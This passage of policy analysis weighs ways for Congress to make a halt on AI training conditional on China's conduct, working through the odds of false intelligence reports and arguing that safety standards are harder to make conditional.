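Congress could also make the halt conditional on what other countries do. Under one design, the halt begins when the President finds that China has adopted an equivalent limit. The United States risks almost nothing before then, so China would have little evidence that the United States would stop. Under a second design, used in the nuclear testing law, the halt begins at once and ends if a foreign state breaks the limit. This gives a rival more reason to believe the United States and a reason not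 to cheat, since cheating would end the American halt.

The second design worked for nuclear tests partly because instruments around the world can detect an underground explosion of any size that matters. Evidence of a secret training run would be less clear. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China is cheating, that American intelligence would report real cheating 60% of the time, and that it would wrongly report cheating 10% of the time if China were complying. Four in ten of the halts ended by such a report would then end by mistake. If no report came, there would still be a 10% chance that China was cheating. The statute could require the President to present the evidence and give the other country 30 days to answer before training resumed.

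A safety standard is harder to make conditional on what other countries do without undermining its purpose. If an agency has refused a model because nobody can show that it is safe, a training run in China does not make it safer. Congress could still suspend the standard because of foreign competition, but it would be accepting the danger in order to compete and should say so. A standard can also be more believable while it lasts, because the reason for it does not depend on what rivals do. A foreign government that accepted that reason would expect the United States to keep the standard even if no other country joined.
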